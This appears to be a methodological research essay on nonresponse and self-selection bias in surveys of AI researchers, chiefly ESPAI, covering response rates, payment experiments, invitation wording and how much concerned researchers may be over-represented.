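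The same caution applies to comparisons between surveys. If the relative difference between concerned researchers' response rate and that of others were the same in the UCL survey and ESPAI, the bias would be the same, even though the surveys' overall response rates differ. At the UCL survey's response rate of 4%, a correlation of 0.05 would produce an error of 11 or 12 points, about twice ESPAI's, but this would require concerned researchers to respond at a rate of 5.5% and the others at 3.4%, a much larger relative difference than in the ESPAI example.

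Meng explains that nobody can estimate the correlation from the survey itself, because its data include only people who answered. Pollsters can calculate it after an election, when they learn the true result. No later event reveals what all AI researchers think about AI risk, so any value for ESPAI has to come from indirect evidence or assumptions.

### The 60% rule

Some critics of ESPAI argue that a survey with a response rate below about 60% deserves little trust, and point out that some medical journals won't publish one. The argument has respectable support. *Spot-on studies*, an editorial in the BC Medical Journal, says that "no meaningful information can be obtained" from surveys with response rates under 20%, because it is only an assumption that the other 80% would have answered the same way. *Response rates in postal surveys of healthcare professionals between 1996 and 2005* (2009)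 urges editors to consider rejecting surveys with low response rates, especially those that don't try to examine the consequences.

The journals' rules are looser than the critics suggest. JAMA's instructions have asked for a response rate of generally at least 60% and a description of the nonresponders. The BMJ's current instructions to authors, *Article types and preparation*, set no minimum response rate, although people often cite The BMJ as a journal that does. The review *Reporting Guidelines for Survey Research* (2011) covers the instructions of 165 medical journals, 154 of which gave no guidance on how to report a survey.

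Carley-Baxter, Hill and colleagues (2009), in *Does Response Rate Matter?*, asked editors at 33 journals in health, the social sciences and statistics about their standards. None of the 38 who answered the question had a written minimum, and five had an unwritten one. About 90% considered the response rate at least somewhat important, yet the surveys they published had rates anywhere from 16% to 91%. (Only 43% of the editors responded, so this survey would itself fail a 60% rule.)

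A strict 60% rule would exclude most surveys of professionals. According to *Eating disorders*, a study of Norwegian dentists with a 40% response rate, only about 35% of published surveys of US healthcare providers reached 60% in 2005–2008, and none did in 2009.

The meta-analyses give a better reason to doubt a 60% cutoff than the number of surveys that fail it. If response rates predict bias poorly, the cutoff will reject many accurate results and accept many inaccurate ones. By the basic formula, a survey with a 60% response rate and a 20-point difference between responders and nonresponders has a bias of 8 points, while one with a 15% response rate and a 5-point difference has a bias of about 4.

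Groves and Peytcheva found that the response rate is a poor guide to the size of the bias, not that the bias is small. A higher response rate also limits how large the bias can be. If 60% of the people invited respond and 40% of them are concerned, the true share must be between 24% and 64%, even if all the nonresponders are on the same side. With a 15% response rate, it could be anywhere from 6% to 91%. The critics are wrong to treat ESPAI's response rate as proof that its results are biased, but they are right that those results need support from outside the survey far more than the results of a survey that most people answered.

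### What a 15% response rate supports

Some claims hold whatever the nonresponders think. In 2023, 38% of the 2,704 people who answered ESPAI's question on long-run outcomes gave an "extremely bad" outcome a probability of at least 10%. That is about 1,030 researchers, or 5.6% of those invited at a working address. So more than a thousand researchers who had recently published at leading venues saw a substantial risk.

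Comparisons between the three versions of the extinction question are also fairly safe from nonresponse bias. Each respondent got a version at random, so selection cannot explain why the version about losing control of AI got higher answers. Nonrespondents might still have reacted differently to the wording.

Estimates of change over time are less certain, though a bias that stays constant between waves doesn't affect them. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome fell by 10 percentage points between 2022 and 2023. Nonresponse could explain the whole drop only if the bias changed by 10 points in about a year, while the response rate changed by only two. The 2023 survey also added four venues, which makes the comparison harder because it changed who was on the list as well as who answered.

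The claim that 38% of AI researchers hold this view assumes that opinions on AI risk had little to do with who answered. If the correlation between holding the view and responding were 0.05, the share among everyone invited would be about 32%, and if it were −0.05, about 44%. Neither the response rate nor the margin of error can show which figure is closer to the truth. Judging that requires evidence about how the organisers recruited people and about those who did not respond.

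## Deciding whether and how much to pay respondents

Payment can raise the response rate, change who responds, or both. Like reminders, it reduces bias only if it has the most effect on people who would otherwise be underrepresented.

### Who responds to money

People who care about a topic will often answer questions about it for free, so payment matters more for recruiting those who don't. Suppose one researcher in five is strongly interested in the future of AI, and that without payment 20% of them answer a survey about it, compared with 8% of everyone else. The response rate is about 10%, and interested researchers make up 38% of the responders. Now suppose a payment raises the two rates to 22% and 15%. The response rate rises to about 16%, and the interested share falls to 27%, closer to the true 20%. This makes the answers about extinction risk more accurate to the extent that interest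 is correlated with concern.

The counterargument is that a fixed payment matters less to people who earn more, so it could replace selection by interest with selection by income. The 2023 ESPAI took a median of 16 minutes, so its $50 payment came to almost $190 an hour. In 16 minutes, a PhD student on $40,000 a year earns about $5, while an industry researcher on $500,000 earns about $67, which is more than the payment. In the comments on AI Impacts' announcement of the results, one defender of the survey argued that payment leaves less room for selection by opinion, but conceded that it probably favours academics and junior employees.

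If paying respondents makes the sample more junior but less skewed toward people who have thought a lot about AI risk, that is probably a good trade for the extinction questions. AI Impacts found that seniority made little difference to how likely people thought an "extremely bad" outcome was, whereas Grace and colleagues report that people who had thought more about AI risk gave such an outcome higher probabilities. Industry researchers were under-represented in 2023, but this doesn't show that the payment was the cause, because they may be busier.

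### The 2023 experiment

Before the main mailing in 2023, AI Impacts put its 20,066 addresses in random order. It offered the first 1,003 people $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and the next 1,003 nothing. Both groups got the invitation on 11 October and a reminder on 13 October. Grace and colleagues report that by 15 October the response rate was "substantially higher" in the paid group, and the organisers decided to pay everyone, including the unpaid group.

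Neither their description of the experiment nor AI Impacts' page about the survey gives either group's response rate or compares the two groups' opinions.

According to AI Impacts, 8–9% of people responded in 2022 before the organisers sent reminders. If the unpaid group in the experiment responded at about 8%, a gap of more than 2.5 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The organisers considered the gap substantial, so it was probably at least that large, and payment likely did affect the response rate.

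The experiment was large enough to test whether paying $50 brings in more respondents, but it could have detected only a very large difference in views between paid and unpaid respondents. At an 8% response rate, the unpaid group would have produced about 75 respondents. Even if the paid group had produced 50% more, the share of concerned researchers would have had to differ between the groups by about 14 percentage points to stand out from chance.

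The comparison also lasted only four days. Part of the gap may have arisen because payment made people answer sooner, and some of the unpaid group would have answered after a later reminder without payment. In 2022, the response rate roughly doubled after reminders. Paying everyone was a sensible way to get more responses, but it ended the comparison before anyone could see how much of the gap would last.

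AI Impacts could still check whether the paid group's responders included more students and fewer industry researchers than the unpaid group's, because workplaces and citation counts are mostly public. With so few responders, this would reveal only large differences.

### The $100 offer

Commenting on the same AI Impacts announcement, a critic suggested inviting fewer people and paying them $100. Katja Grace replied that the organisers had tried $100 "last year and if anything it lowered the response rate". She was presumably referring to the 2022 wave, although AI Impacts' account of that wave doesn't mention payment. She gave no figures in that reply, and the critic, who found a fall hard to believe, asked whether it was statistically significant.

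The doubt is reasonable. Grace has said that she tested different logos and affiliations in 2022 by sending tiny batches of invitations one after another, while also varying other parts of the email. If she tested the $100 offer the same way, chance could easily explain the result. With two batches of 100 people, a drop from 8% to 3% would not be statistically significant.

A real drop is still possible. An email from strangers promising $100 for a short survey looks like a scam, and spam filters may catch it. Payment can also make the survey feel like a job rather than a favour, and busy researchers may be more likely to turn down a job. But without the batch sizes and response rates, Grace's report is only weak evidence that $100 doesn't work much better than a smaller sum, and hardly any evidence that it lowers the response rate.

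### Evidence from other surveys

ESPAI promises payment to people who take the survey, but experiments have mostly found that paying people before they answer works better. *Estimating the Effect of Incentives on Mail Survey Response Rates* (Allan Church, 1993) combined the results of 38 studies. Cash enclosed with the questionnaire raised response rates by an average of 19 percentage points, while cash promised on return raised them by about 4.5 points, an effect Church could not distinguish from zero. The usual explanation is that people who have already received something feel obliged to return the favour.

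Online surveys usually promise payment too, and the effects are small. *Incentives in Web Studies* (Göritz, 2006) found that incentives raised the odds of starting a survey by 19%, which would turn a response rate of 8% into 9.4%. If $50 had worked no better than that on AI researchers, the effect would probably have been too small to detect in the 2023 experiment. Many of the incentives Göritz studied were small sums or lottery tickets, so it makes sense that $50 had a larger effect.

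**High earners.** Physicians are the best-studied group of busy, well-paid professionals, and they do respond to money:

- Sandra Berry and David Kanouse, in *Physician Response to a Mailed Survey* (1987), got a response rate of 78% when they enclosed a $20 cheque and 66% when they promised one.
- David Asch and colleagues, in *Conducting Physician Mail Surveys on a Limited Budget* (1998), got 46% with a $2 bill and 61% with a $5 bill.
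- Nancy Keating and colleagues, in *Randomized Trial of $20 Versus $50 Incentives to Increase Physician Survey Response Rates* (2008), got 52% with $20 and 68% with $50.

The last two experiments suggest steeply diminishing returns. An extra $3 raised the response rate by 15 points in one, and an extra $30 raised it by 16 points in the other, although they surveyed different physicians ten years apart. The $5 payment worked even though it is trivial next to a physician's hourly pay. If small sums work as a gesture, a high salary matters less than the calculation for the researcher earning $500,000 implies. But ESPAI's promised $50 is more like a fee, so that calculation may still apply.

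The physician results may not apply to AI researchers, because most of these physicians responded even without the larger payment, while most AI researchers don't respond to surveys.

A closer parallel is *Incentivizing responses in international organization elite surveys*, which tested several incentives on World Bank staff. None raised the response rate above the control group's 8.4%. The worst was a lottery for Amazon gift cards, which lowered the rate by 2.9 points, or about a third. The result contradicts earlier findings from international non-governmental organisations, and the paper concludes that incentives work differently in different kinds of organisation. This is a good reason to run a pilot, as AI Impacts did, before deciding to pay.

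**Bias.** There is much less evidence on whether payment makes the answers more representative. Robert Groves, Stanley Presser and Sarah Dipko tested this in *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (2004) by asking groups such as teachers and new parents to take surveys on topics that did or didn't concern them. People were more likely to cooperate when the topic concerned them, but there was no clear evidence that payment weakened this tendency. Eleanor Singer and Cong Ye reviewed the field in *The Use and Effects of Incentives in Surveys* (2013) and found many studies of response rates but few of nonresponse bias.

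To support their decision to pay, Grace and colleagues cite *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Employer Reviews* (2021) by Ioana Marinescu and colleagues. People with strong feelings about an employer are the most likely to review it unprompted, and the study found that some incentives brought in more moderate opinions. A similar effect in ESPAI would mean a smaller share of respondents who are certain of doom or certain there is no risk. That could change the mean, but it would not change the median if the two extremes were about equally over-represented.

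It is well established that payment can raise response rates. It is plausible that payment also reduces bias, but this is largely untested. The 15% response rate in 2023 would probably have been lower without the $50 payment, but it is unknown how much closer the payment brought the 5% median to the view of everyone invited.

### What other surveys of AI researchers offered

Organisers have tried most of the obvious options:

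| Survey | Offer |
|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | No payment mentioned |
| Zhang's survey, 2019 | Lottery for gift cards |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | Donation to charity |
| ESPAI 2023 | $50 or a donation |
| Survey on AI consciousness, 2024 | $50 gift voucher |

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports the 2024 survey, which had 582 AI researchers. Müller and Bostrom apparently paid no one and had the highest response rate of the surveys in the table with an available rate, but the surveys differ in too many ways for a comparison to show the effect of payment.

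Lotteries and charitable donations may do little to raise response rates, though they appeal to organisers because they are easy to administer. In an experiment with a Canadian mail survey, Keith Warriner and colleagues found that cash raised the response rate but lotteries and donations did not (*Charities, No; Lotteries, No; Cash, Yes*, 1996).

Even an offer of direct payment doesn't guarantee a high response rate. Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed AI researchers about their views. The invitations offered to pay researchers for their time and didn't mention AI safety, but the response rate was very low, and Gates thinks this biased the sample towards friendly people.

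### Practical problems

Sending $50 to respondents around the world can be difficult. Some ESPAI participants could not receive rewards through the survey's payment service, and the invitation warned that only donations would be available in some countries. Elsewhere, participants could choose between a gift card, a prepaid Mastercard and a donation to one of 15 charities, with the options depending on the country of their IP address. The 2024 consciousness survey had to use a second payment service for researchers in China and Israel.

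These restrictions can cause bias of their own. If researchers in one country can only donate their $50 while researchers in another can keep it, the offer is probably less attractive in the first country, and fewer people there will respond. This matters most for China, because so many AI authors work there. Organisers should check which countries their payment service covers before sending invitations, and state the options for each country in the email.

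Many companies and public bodies also limit what their staff may accept from outsiders. US federal ethics rules, for example, generally cap gifts offered because of someone's official position at $20 an occasion. A researcher who is unsure about the rules may find it easier to ignore the invitation. Letting respondents decline the money or give it to charity helps, as long as the invitation mentions this option.

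Some of the money goes unclaimed. Paying $50 to all 2,778 responders in 2023 would have cost $138,900, but AI Impacts gives round figures of about $100,000, or $50 each for some 2,000 people. If these are about right, more than a quarter of the responders were not paid, because they couldn't receive the money, didn't claim it or didn't want it.

Money can also attract people who shouldn't be in the survey. This is a serious problem for surveys with a public link, where one person can use a bot to collect many payments. ESPAI's private links make fraud difficult, although a busy professor could still pass the link to a student. Someone who only wants the $50 may also click through without thinking. Checking for very short completion times would catch some of the people who do this.

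### A smaller sample with higher pay

The critic in the forum discussion proposed offering $100 each to a random 4,000 researchers instead of $50 each to about 20,000. Another commenter objected that this would cost $400,000, which assumes everyone would respond. The critic doubted that the higher pay would double the response rate, but pointed out that even a 30% rate, or 1,200 responses, would cost only $120,000.

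The table shows the proposal at three response rates, assuming that all 4,000 addresses work and that everyone claims the money. The last column is the 95% margin of error if 40% of responders are concerned about AI risk.

| Design | Response rate | Responses | Cost | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18,459 people at $50 (as in 2023) | 15% | 2,778 | $138,900 | 1.8 points |
| 4,000 people at $100 | 15% | 600 | $60,000 | 3.9 points |
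| 4,000 people at $100 | 20% | 800 | $80,000 | 3.4 points |
| 4,000 people at $100 | 30% | 1,200 | $120,000 | 2.8 points |

A rate of 30% looks optimistic, given Grace's experience with $100 and the diminishing returns among physicians, but the proposal doesn't depend on it. Suppose 31% of all invited researchers are concerned, and concerned researchers are 1.5 times as likely to respond as the others. Then 40% of respondents will be concerned, a bias of 9 points. If higher pay lowers the selection ratio from 1.5 to 1.25, the bias falls to about 5 points. That reduction outweighs the one or two points of precision lost to fewer responses. If higher pay doesn't change the ratio, the smaller survey has the same 9-point bias as the larger one and only slightly more total error.

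The smaller survey would provide less detail. ESPAI gives each person only some of its questions, and in 2023 each of its 39 questions about when AI will manage a specific task got around 250 answers. With 1,200 responders, that would fall to about 110. Comparisons between countries or career stages would also be based on fewer answers. The large design is therefore better for a survey about many aspects of AI progress, but the small one is suitable if the main purpose is to find out how many researchers are worried.

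A shorter list would also make other methods practical. Organisers could check every address by hand or write to people through colleagues they know. They could also pay in advance by putting a $10 gift code in every invitation, which would cost at most $40,000 for 4,000 people, compared with about $185,000 for the 2023 list. An unexpected gift code might look like a scam, so this too would need a pilot.

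However, neither design can show whether payment changes the results, because everyone gets the same offer. Organisers can only measure this effect by offering different amounts to randomly chosen groups and comparing the answers. AI Impacts has similarly suggested paying some respondents much more than $50 to estimate the effect.

Suppose the organisers offer $50 to 2,000 people and $200 to another 2,000, and 15% and 30% respond. They would get 300 and 600 responses and pay $135,000 in total, about the maximum cost of the 2023 payments. If 40% of the $50 group's responders are concerned, and the extra people who answer for $200 are like the remaining nonresponders in the example above, about 35% of the $200 group's responders will be concerned. The experiment would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting this 5-point difference.

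Offering $200 to 2,000 people and $50 to everyone else on the 2023 list would raise the chance to about two in three, but it would also raise the cost to about $243,000. Alternatively, the organisers could repeat the cheaper experiment in three waves and pool the results, which would raise the chance to about three in four without increasing the budget of any one wave.

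## Writing the invitation and checking for self-selection

Besides any payment, the invitation email describes the survey's topic and names who is running it, which can attract researchers with some opinions and put off those with others. AI Impacts tries to limit this problem by keeping the topic vague. Evidence on whether that works has to come mostly from the people who answered.

### Leverage-salience theory

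In *Leverage-Saliency Theory of Survey Participation* (2000), Robert Groves, Eleanor Singer and Amy Corning proposed the most widely used account of how people decide whether to take part in a survey. They argued that each feature of a request, such as the topic, the payment or who is asking, matters more to some people than to others. A feature's leverage is how much it matters to a person, and is positive if it encourages them to take part and negative if it discourages them. Its salience is how prominent the request makes it. Roughly, a person takes part if the sum of leverage times salience across all the features is above zero.

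The table applies this to two imaginary researchers who each receive one of two emails. All the numbers are made up.

| Feature | Leverage, worried researcher | Leverage, unworried researcher | Salience, vague email | Salience, email about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk as the topic | +4 | −2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Payment | +3 | +3 | 1 | 1 |
| Time it takes | −2 | −2 | 1 | 1 |

With the vague email, the worried researcher's total is 0.4 + 3 − 2, or 1.4, and the unworried researcher's is 0.8, so both answer. With the email about risk, the totals are 5 and −1, so only the worried researcher answers, even though the questions and payment are the same.

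Groves, Singer and Corning tested their theory by looking at civic duty and cash. Cash made less difference to people who were active in their communities, because they already had a reason to take part. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) explains that if a survey's topic influences who takes part, the resulting bias will show up in the questions about that topic. For ESPAI, those are the questions people quote most.

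A vague invitation lowers the salience of AI risk (how prominent the topic is in the request) but not its leverage (how much the topic affects a recipient's decision to respond). Anyone who guesses the topic will react as if the email had stated it.

### Experiments on interest in the topic

*The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* (Groves, Presser and Dipko, 2004) describes an experiment with five survey topics and samples from five populations, each with a known connection to one of the topics. People's odds of cooperating were roughly 40% higher when the topic matched their group.

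In a survey with a response rate like ESPAI's, 40% higher odds of responding would be a modest difference. If 12% of uninterested researchers respond, about 16% of interested ones do. Suppose 30% of the people invited are interested in the future of AI. They would then make up 36% of responders, 6 percentage points more than their share of the people invited.

The error in the share who are concerned would be much smaller, because interest and concern are different things. If half of the interested researchers and 30% of the others are concerned, the true share is 36% and the survey would find about 37%. The error would be much larger if people responded because they were concerned.

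Groves and six colleagues followed this up with more randomised experiments in *Experiments in Producing Nonresponse Bias* (2006). They tested whether people with a likely interest in the stated topic took part more often, and whether this biased the estimates most closely related to the topic. The results were mixed on both points, so invitees' likely interest in the topic does not guarantee a large bias.

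These experiments may understate the effect of interest in the topic, because they used group membership as a proxy for interest. Many teachers, for example, don't want to answer questions about education. An ideal study would measure each person's interests and then send them several independent requests on different topics, but Groves and his colleagues considered this practically impossible.

Boyle, Berman and colleagues (2019), in *Topic Salience and Propensity to Respond to Surveys*, tried to get closer to that design with nearly 2,000 members of an online panel. They asked members how important it would be to take part in government surveys on each of seven topics, and then how likely they would be to take part. Of those who rated a topic very important, 47% said they definitely would, compared with 5% of those who rated a topic "not too important". After discounting for people who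 say they will take part but don't, Boyle and colleagues estimated response rates of 58% and 13%.

This implies that interested people are more than four times as likely to respond, compared with about 1.3 times in the example based on the 2004 experiment. The larger figure is probably far too high, because it relies on what people said they would do, and asking how important it is to take part is close to asking how likely one is to take part. The people surveyed had also all already joined a survey panel. For AI researchers, the true ratio could be anywhere between the two figures or outside that range.

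Keusch's *The role of topic interest and topic salience* cites a 1997 study by Tuten in which interest in the topic named in the subject line strongly influenced whether people opened an email or deleted it unread. Most of ESPAI's nonresponders never opened the survey, so the subject line and first sentence may matter more than the rest of the invitation.

### Response rates in the Müller and Bostrom groups

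The survey by Müller and Bostrom shows how widely response rates can differ between groups that receive nearly the same request:

| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Mean probability of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 65% | 24% |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 18% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 8% |
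| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 10% | 6% |

Response rates rose with how worried the groups were. Worried people may have been keener to answer, but the groups also differed in how well they knew the organisers. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, and they think this explains the differences in response rates. They also announced the survey at the general-intelligence meeting, about ten days before sending it. Most people in the other two groups had probably never heard of them.

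The Greek association's 10% response rate is probably also due to how its members were invited. The organisers could not get their individual addresses, so they sent a message to the mailing list, which is easier to ignore than the personal email with a private link that everyone else received.

Enthusiasm for general AI can't be the whole explanation either. About half of the philosophy conference's participants answered, even though many were critical of claims that AI would progress easily and they got the survey more than a year after the event. Some of the nonresponders had come for a workshop on the web and philosophy. Its roughly 15 participants may have been less interested in the subject.

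Four groups are too few to separate the effect of interest in the topic from the effects of knowing the organisers and of how the request arrived. The table also doesn't show whether the more worried people within each group were more likely to answer, which is the question that matters for ESPAI's single list of authors.

### The ESPAI invitation

In 2023 the invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. According to AI Impacts, people could still have inferred more from the organisers' names and affiliations, from having seen an earlier wave, or from following links in the email. (They could also open the survey, look at the first questions and leave.)

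The links reveal little about extinction. One led to the abstract of the 2016 paper, which is entirely about when AI will reach various milestones, and another to a web page about the 2022 survey, where extinction is mentioned only later on. The 2022 invitation linked to the Google Scholar entry for the 2016 paper. Few people check the references in a survey invitation, and those who do are probably already unusually interested.

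The organisers' names are a bigger concern. Katja Grace reports that four of the 1,580 responders in 2024 mentioned her first name in their written comments, and two of the four said they were familiar with her. This count is only a minimum, because most people who recognise an organiser would have no reason to write it down, and it leaves out anyone who did not respond because they recognised her.

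AI Impacts has two better arguments that recognition of its name doesn't explain the result. First, hardly anyone had heard of the organisation in 2016, yet the response rate was higher than in 2023 and the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same 5%. Second, if recognition were behind the result, one would expect the effect to be strongest in certain groups, such as people who studied in the United States or work in industry. In 2023, the median was at least 5% in all the groups the organisers compared, including people who had studied in Europe and Asia.

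Both arguments rely on the median, so they make it unlikely that recognition created the 5% figure but don't rule out an effect on the mean or on the share of respondents who gave at least 10%.

More than a few researchers probably also know of the survey. AI Impacts itself notes that every wave has attracted a lot of attention, and that the 2016 paper was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017. A researcher who has never heard of Grace may well remember a headline about AI experts and extinction, and connect it with an email about the future of AI.

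### The 2022 trial of logos and affiliations

In 2022, Grace tested invitations with different combinations of names and logos. The organisations included the University of Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute (Bostrom's research centre at Oxford), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, known for warning that AI could cause human extinction) and AI Impacts. Some invitations had no logo. Every combination of logos had a response rate of 8–9% before reminders.

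Response rates varied more across the affiliations, but with no sensible pattern. The rate was especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with the Future of Humanity Institute. Grace attributed this to chance and concluded that she would probably have seen an effect if the MIRI or AI Impacts logo had noticeably encouraged people to take part.

She also points out that this was "not a careful scientific experiment". She sent small batches one after another and varied the rest of the email, so any difference in response rate between two logos could come from the wording or the day of the week. She also concentrated on the versions that seemed to be doing well, because she wanted to raise the response rate, and this favours versions that were lucky early on.

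Each logo may also have gone to too few people to show a difference. AI Impacts doesn't give the batch sizes, but if each logo went to 500 people in total, one logo would have needed a response rate of about 12%, against 8.5% for another, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

Even a large and properly randomised trial can miss self-selection if it compares only response rates, because a logo can attract one kind of person and put off another. Suppose 30% of the people invited are concerned about AI risk and the rest are not, and both groups respond at a rate of 8.5% without a logo. With the MIRI logo, 12% of the concerned people respond and 7% of the others do. The overall rate is still 8.5%, because 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 7 = 8.5, but the concerned share of responders has risen from 30% to 42%.

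So the similar response rates are some evidence that no logo made everyone much more or much less likely to respond, but very weak evidence that the logos didn't change who answered. To test that, the organisers would have to compare how people who saw different logos answered the extinction questions. AI Impacts may still have the data to do this for 2022, though the comparison would have all the flaws of the trial.

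### Invitations that name risk

Müller and Bostrom were far more open about their subject. They told the most-cited authors in their letter that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, so anyone who read that far could guess the organisers' interests. In the questionnaire, however, they avoided terms that might associate it with particular groups or opinions, such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", and coined "high-level machine intelligence" instead.

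The letter also asked people to respond "even (or especially) if you think this exercise is futile or misguided". This is a sensible line to include because it gives people who dislike the premise a reason to answer, but 71 of the 100 authors still did not reply.

Gates's interview invitations did not mention AI safety, but the first sample question was "What do you think are the largest benefits and risks of AI?" Gates recalls that usually fewer than 5% of the researchers from NeurIPS and ICML replied. Those who did were friendly, had time, and wanted to talk about their work, to help, or to earn the money.

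None of these motives has an obvious connection with views on AI risk, which is mildly reassuring. But Gates spoke only to people who agreed, and someone who is quietly worried about AI can also seem like a friendly person who likes talking about work. An interview is also a bigger commitment than a 16-minute survey, and Gates did not test different versions of the email, so the low response rate can't be attributed to the word "risks".

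A direct test of self-selection would be easy to add to the next ESPAI wave. The organisers could mention AI risk in the invitation to a random quarter of the list and use the usual vague wording for the rest. With a list and response rate like 2023's, this would give about 690 responders in one group and 2,080 in the other. If around 40% of responders assign at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, a gap between the groups of more than about 4 percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

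If naming the risk openly hardly changed the answers, the hints that people can pick up from a vague email could hardly matter either. A large difference in answers would show that the wording influences who responds, and it would then be worth finding out how many people guess from the vague version that the survey is about risk. In either case, the test would not detect selection by general interest in the future of AI, because both emails would mention that subject.

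### Responders with a particular interest in AI risk

People who work on AI safety are probably over-represented among ESPAI's respondents. Grace says they often know about the survey and are enthusiastic about it, and a handful have written to check that colleagues interested in safety had received their invitations. The organisers' main evidence that this group is small comes from asking respondents how much they had thought about the "social impacts of smarter-than-human machines". The possible answers were very little, a little, a moderate amount, a lot and a great deal.

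It is not entirely clear which answers the quoted figure of 10.3% covers. Grace and colleagues describe it as the share who had thought "extensively" about the subject, but "extensively" was not one of the answer options. AI Impacts uses it for people who reported "a particular interest", a phrase that appears only in the example for the top answer, "a great deal", so the figure seems to cover that answer alone. If so, it excludes everyone who answered "a lot", whose example in the survey was having thought enough to have one's own views.

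The difference affects what can be concluded from the figure. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a probability of at least 5%. If the 10.3% were removed, and all of them had answered 5% or more, 53% of the remaining respondents (47.7 of 89.7 percentage points) would still be at 5% or above, and the median would still be 5%. The share giving at least 10% would fall from 38% to no lower than 31%.

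By the same calculation, the median would drop below 5% only if one removed more than 16% of responders, all of whom had answered 5% or above. The share who chose the top answer is safely under that limit, but the share who chose either of the top two might not be. The anonymised data are public, so anyone can look up the share who answered "a lot" and repeat the calculation.

Removing people altogether is a harsh test, since any representative sample would include some researchers with a particular interest in AI risk. Some of these researchers will also have thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines and decided that they pose no danger. So 10.3% is a reasonable upper limit for the share of responders who belong to the AI safety community.

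This does not show that such people responded at a normal rate, because nobody knows what share of the invitees they make up. They are not over-represented if that share is 10%, but if it is 3%, about 52% of them must have responded, compared with 14% of everyone else.

### The median among people who had thought little

AI Impacts regards another result as stronger evidence. Among people who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. AI Impacts argues that someone who has barely thought about a topic is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because of it. These people would also be less likely to know the organisers or guess the questions.

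This is good evidence against one explanation for the 5% median, that committed safety advocates were much more likely to respond. The median is the same without anyone who had thought even a moderate amount about the subject, so it would hold even if advocates had responded at ten times the normal rate.

But selection can also happen among people who have thought little. People can feel uneasy about AI, or find the subject silly, without much thought. A researcher with a vague worry might open an email about the future of AI that a dismissive colleague deletes. Suppose that 42% of the invited people who had thought little would put the risk at 5% or more, and that 16% of them respond, compared with 11% of the rest. Then 51% of the responders in this subgroup would answer 5% or more. Their median would be 5%, although the median for the whole subgroup would be lower.

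Concern also doesn't have to be a major factor in anyone's decision to respond, though the argument assumes it does. In the example, most people in both groups ignore the email, and the two response rates differ by only 5 percentage points. A slight difference in how appealing each group finds the subject line might be enough to produce that gap.

Abraham, Helms and Presser, in *How Social Processes Distort Measurement*, found this kind of selection in the American Time Use Survey, which draws its sample from people who have already taken part in a larger government survey, the Current Population Survey. Many of them had answered questions about volunteering in that earlier survey, so Abraham and colleagues could compare people who went on to answer the time-use survey with those who did not. Those who answered had reported much more volunteering. The same gap appeared within demographic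 subgroups, so adjusting for the size of the subgroups could not remove the bias.

Volunteering may be an extreme case, and concern about AI is probably less closely tied to answering emails than volunteering is. The example still shows why a result that appears in a subgroup can be wrong there too.

The matching medians are also weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. Someone with no settled view may choose 5% to mean "small but not zero", while someone who has thought about the question for years may choose it for a different reason. Grace and colleagues found that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, so the groups differ even where their medians match. If people who have thought a lot about AI risk are over-represented, the mean and the share giving at least 10% are somewhat too high. Publishing both figures for the people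 who had thought little about it would show by how much.

### People who refuse because of their views

Selection also happens when people with certain opinions don't respond. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI who had given a keynote at the philosophy conference, refused to answer the survey by Müller and Bostrom. He called it "a biased questionnaire" and thought that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. The organisers said his response illustrated a wider concern that people who think human-level AI is unlikely, or that the idea is confused, are less likely to answer. They pressed 28 randomly chosen nonresponders to reply, but only three did, too few to tell how common his attitude was.

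In 2024, ESPAI's organisers gave people who didn't want to take the survey a link where they could explain why. Twelve people did, and two of them said that one of their reasons was to prevent consequences they expected from such research, including advocacy for slowing AI progress and attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems".

Dreyfus thought the questions made no sense, whereas these two objected because they expected the answers to have an influence they did not want. A researcher who is very worried about AI's present harms could refuse for the second reason. But people with any of these views would probably have given extinction a low probability, so their absence makes the survey overstate concern about it.

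AI Impacts takes the replies to suggest that people who refused because of their views could make up something like 10% of nonresponders, though it considers this unlikely and says the effect would be small in any case. At 10%, the effect would indeed be small. These people would be about 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have given an extremely bad outcome a probability below 5%, and everyone else resembled the responders, the share of all invited people giving it 5% or more would be 53% instead of 58%, and the median would not change.

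However, two out of twelve is 17%, and at that rate the share would be just under 50%, so the median would fall slightly below 5%. The 95% confidence interval for two out of twelve runs from about 2% to 48%, so the poll is compatible with anything from almost no effect to a very large one.

The twelve were also not a random sample. They ignored or declined a paid survey but then explained why, which people with a strong objection are more likely to do than people who were simply busy. That would make 17% too high. But the figure could also be too low, because, as Grace notes, someone who says they have no time might have found the time if they had been more concerned about the topic. According to the National Research Council, interviewers on two large US health surveys, in 1978 and 2008, recorded much the same reasons for refusing, with lack of interest and lack of time near the top both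 times. People who give either reason may still be refusing partly because of the topic.

Grace also mentions that only a handful of people used the link "out of tens of thousands". If the 2024 list had at least 20,000 people, the response rate that year was below 8%, about half the 2023 rate. In that case, nonrespondents matter even more for the 2024 results.

### Whether a vague invitation still hides the topic

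The wording of the invitation made more difference when few people associated the future of AI with extinction. As of late 2026, surveys of researchers about catastrophic risk are themselves in the news, such as the one Sandle reported on in November. Because of this coverage, a researcher who gets an email about "the future of AI progress" can probably guess that some of the questions will be about risk, even though the email doesn't draw attention to the subject.

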